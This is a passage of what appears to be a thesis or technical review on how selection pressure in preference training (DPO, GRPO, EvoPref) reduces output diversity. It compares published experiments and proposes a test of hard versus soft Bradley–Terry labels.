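The two accounts use "coverage" to measure different things, so their figures for DPO (67.1% and 34.7%) are not comparable, and their nearly equal figures for EvoPref are a coincidence. The thesis adds a control that the paper lacks, training 28 DPO models instead of one. This raised coverage by 19.6 points, more than 40% of EvoPref's lead over a single DPO model. The rest of that lead came with a lower average reward, as expected if selection trades off against variety. Guo still compares collections of models, so neither experiment shows how one model could stay varied through repeated training.

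### Changing only the pressure

A few experiments change how strongly a method selects without changing its reward for rarity. The one closest to evolutionary theory varies tournament size in EvoPref. Guo and colleagues found that median coverage fell from 82.5% with 2 contestants to 81.9% with 3, 80.2% with 5 and 78.1% with 7, over 15 runs per setting. For normally distributed fitness, going from two contestants to seven more than doubles the selection intensity. Coverage fell as the theory predicts, but only by about a third as much as when the preference for unusual scores was removed. The test also used adapters changed by random mutation rather than a policy trained by gradient descent.

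In an experiment closer to the training loop, Li and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Without this division, updates shrink as the rewards in a group become similar, as selection pressure does under proportional selection.

| Reward | Different responses, with division | Different responses, without | Win rate, with division | Win rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
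| Quality only | 2.08 | 2.28 | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Quality times unusual wording | 2.79 | 3.59 | 48.5% | 53.8% |
| Quality times different meaning | 3.35 | 5.49 | 51.6% | 55.2% |

Variety rose in every row, as the selection account predicts. In the first row, without a diversity bonus, the change restored only 0.2 of the 3.2 different responses that the untrained model lost under GRPO. Persistent selection pressure therefore seems to explain a small part of the collapse in this experiment. The larger gains in the other rows depend on the bonus.

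Quality also rose, although a simple trade-off with variety would predict a fall. Li and colleagues explain that when true differences in quality are small, the division magnifies noise in the reward. Selection on noise resembles drift, so removing the division can both protect variety and improve quality. Removing it made little difference on math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO uses the sizes of the gaps with or without the division, so the experiment does not compare ranking with proportional selection. Removing the division also changes the size of the updates.

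In DIVE's ordinary loop, raising the number of samples per prompt from 10 to 50 lowered the n-gram score. More samples should increase selection pressure when the best one is chosen, because the best of 50 is a stricter choice than the best of 10. But DIVE used answer keys that sorted solutions only as correct or incorrect, so the larger sample did not make selection stricter. A larger sample is also more likely to contain enough correct and incorrect solutions for five pairs, so the model probably trained on more data as well.

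Researchers can also control selection by changing how they choose pairs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) compared three ways of choosing from all possible pairs of responses to a prompt. After one round of training, pairs with the smallest gap in reward gave the highest win rates, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest gap. The researchers suspect that training on the largest gaps overfits to cases that are already clear. In a smallest-gap pair, the winner is often an ordinary response that scores only slightly higher than the loser, so this rule selects for reward much less strongly than pairing the best response with the worst.

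The result suggests that weaker selection need not reduce quality, but the comparison measured win rates, not diversity. The result also conflicts with the expectation that a quirk is most likely to decide the winner when two responses are nearly tied. Ko and colleagues got better results with large margins, but they measured the margin by the model's own log ratios, and their test included wrong labels.

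None of these experiments varies the softness of the labels alone. DPO could replace the certain win with the Bradley–Terry probability $P=\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-P\log\sigma(z) - (1-P)\log\sigma(-z),$$

where $z$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log ratios. Its gradient with respect to $z$ has size $|P-\sigma(z)|$. At the start of a round with a rolling reference, a hard label gives every pair a gradient of 0.5, while a soft label gives 0.499 for scores of 9 and 2 but only 0.025 for scores of 5.1 and 5.0. Softening the labels would therefore leave clear wins almost unchanged and make near-ties count one-twentieth as much. Prasad and colleagues' weighting by vote margin has a similar effect, but they did not use it to study diversity.

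No published study appears to have compared rank-based with proportional selection over several rounds of preference training while keeping everything else equal. Comparing hard with soft labels would be a fairly easy way to do this, because both versions could start from the same checkpoint and use the same reward model, prompts, number of samples and rule for choosing pairs. Soft labels make the average update smaller, so an experimenter would have to adjust the learning rate until both versions gained the same reward in the first round. Otherwise the soft-label version could stay more diverse only because it had learned less.
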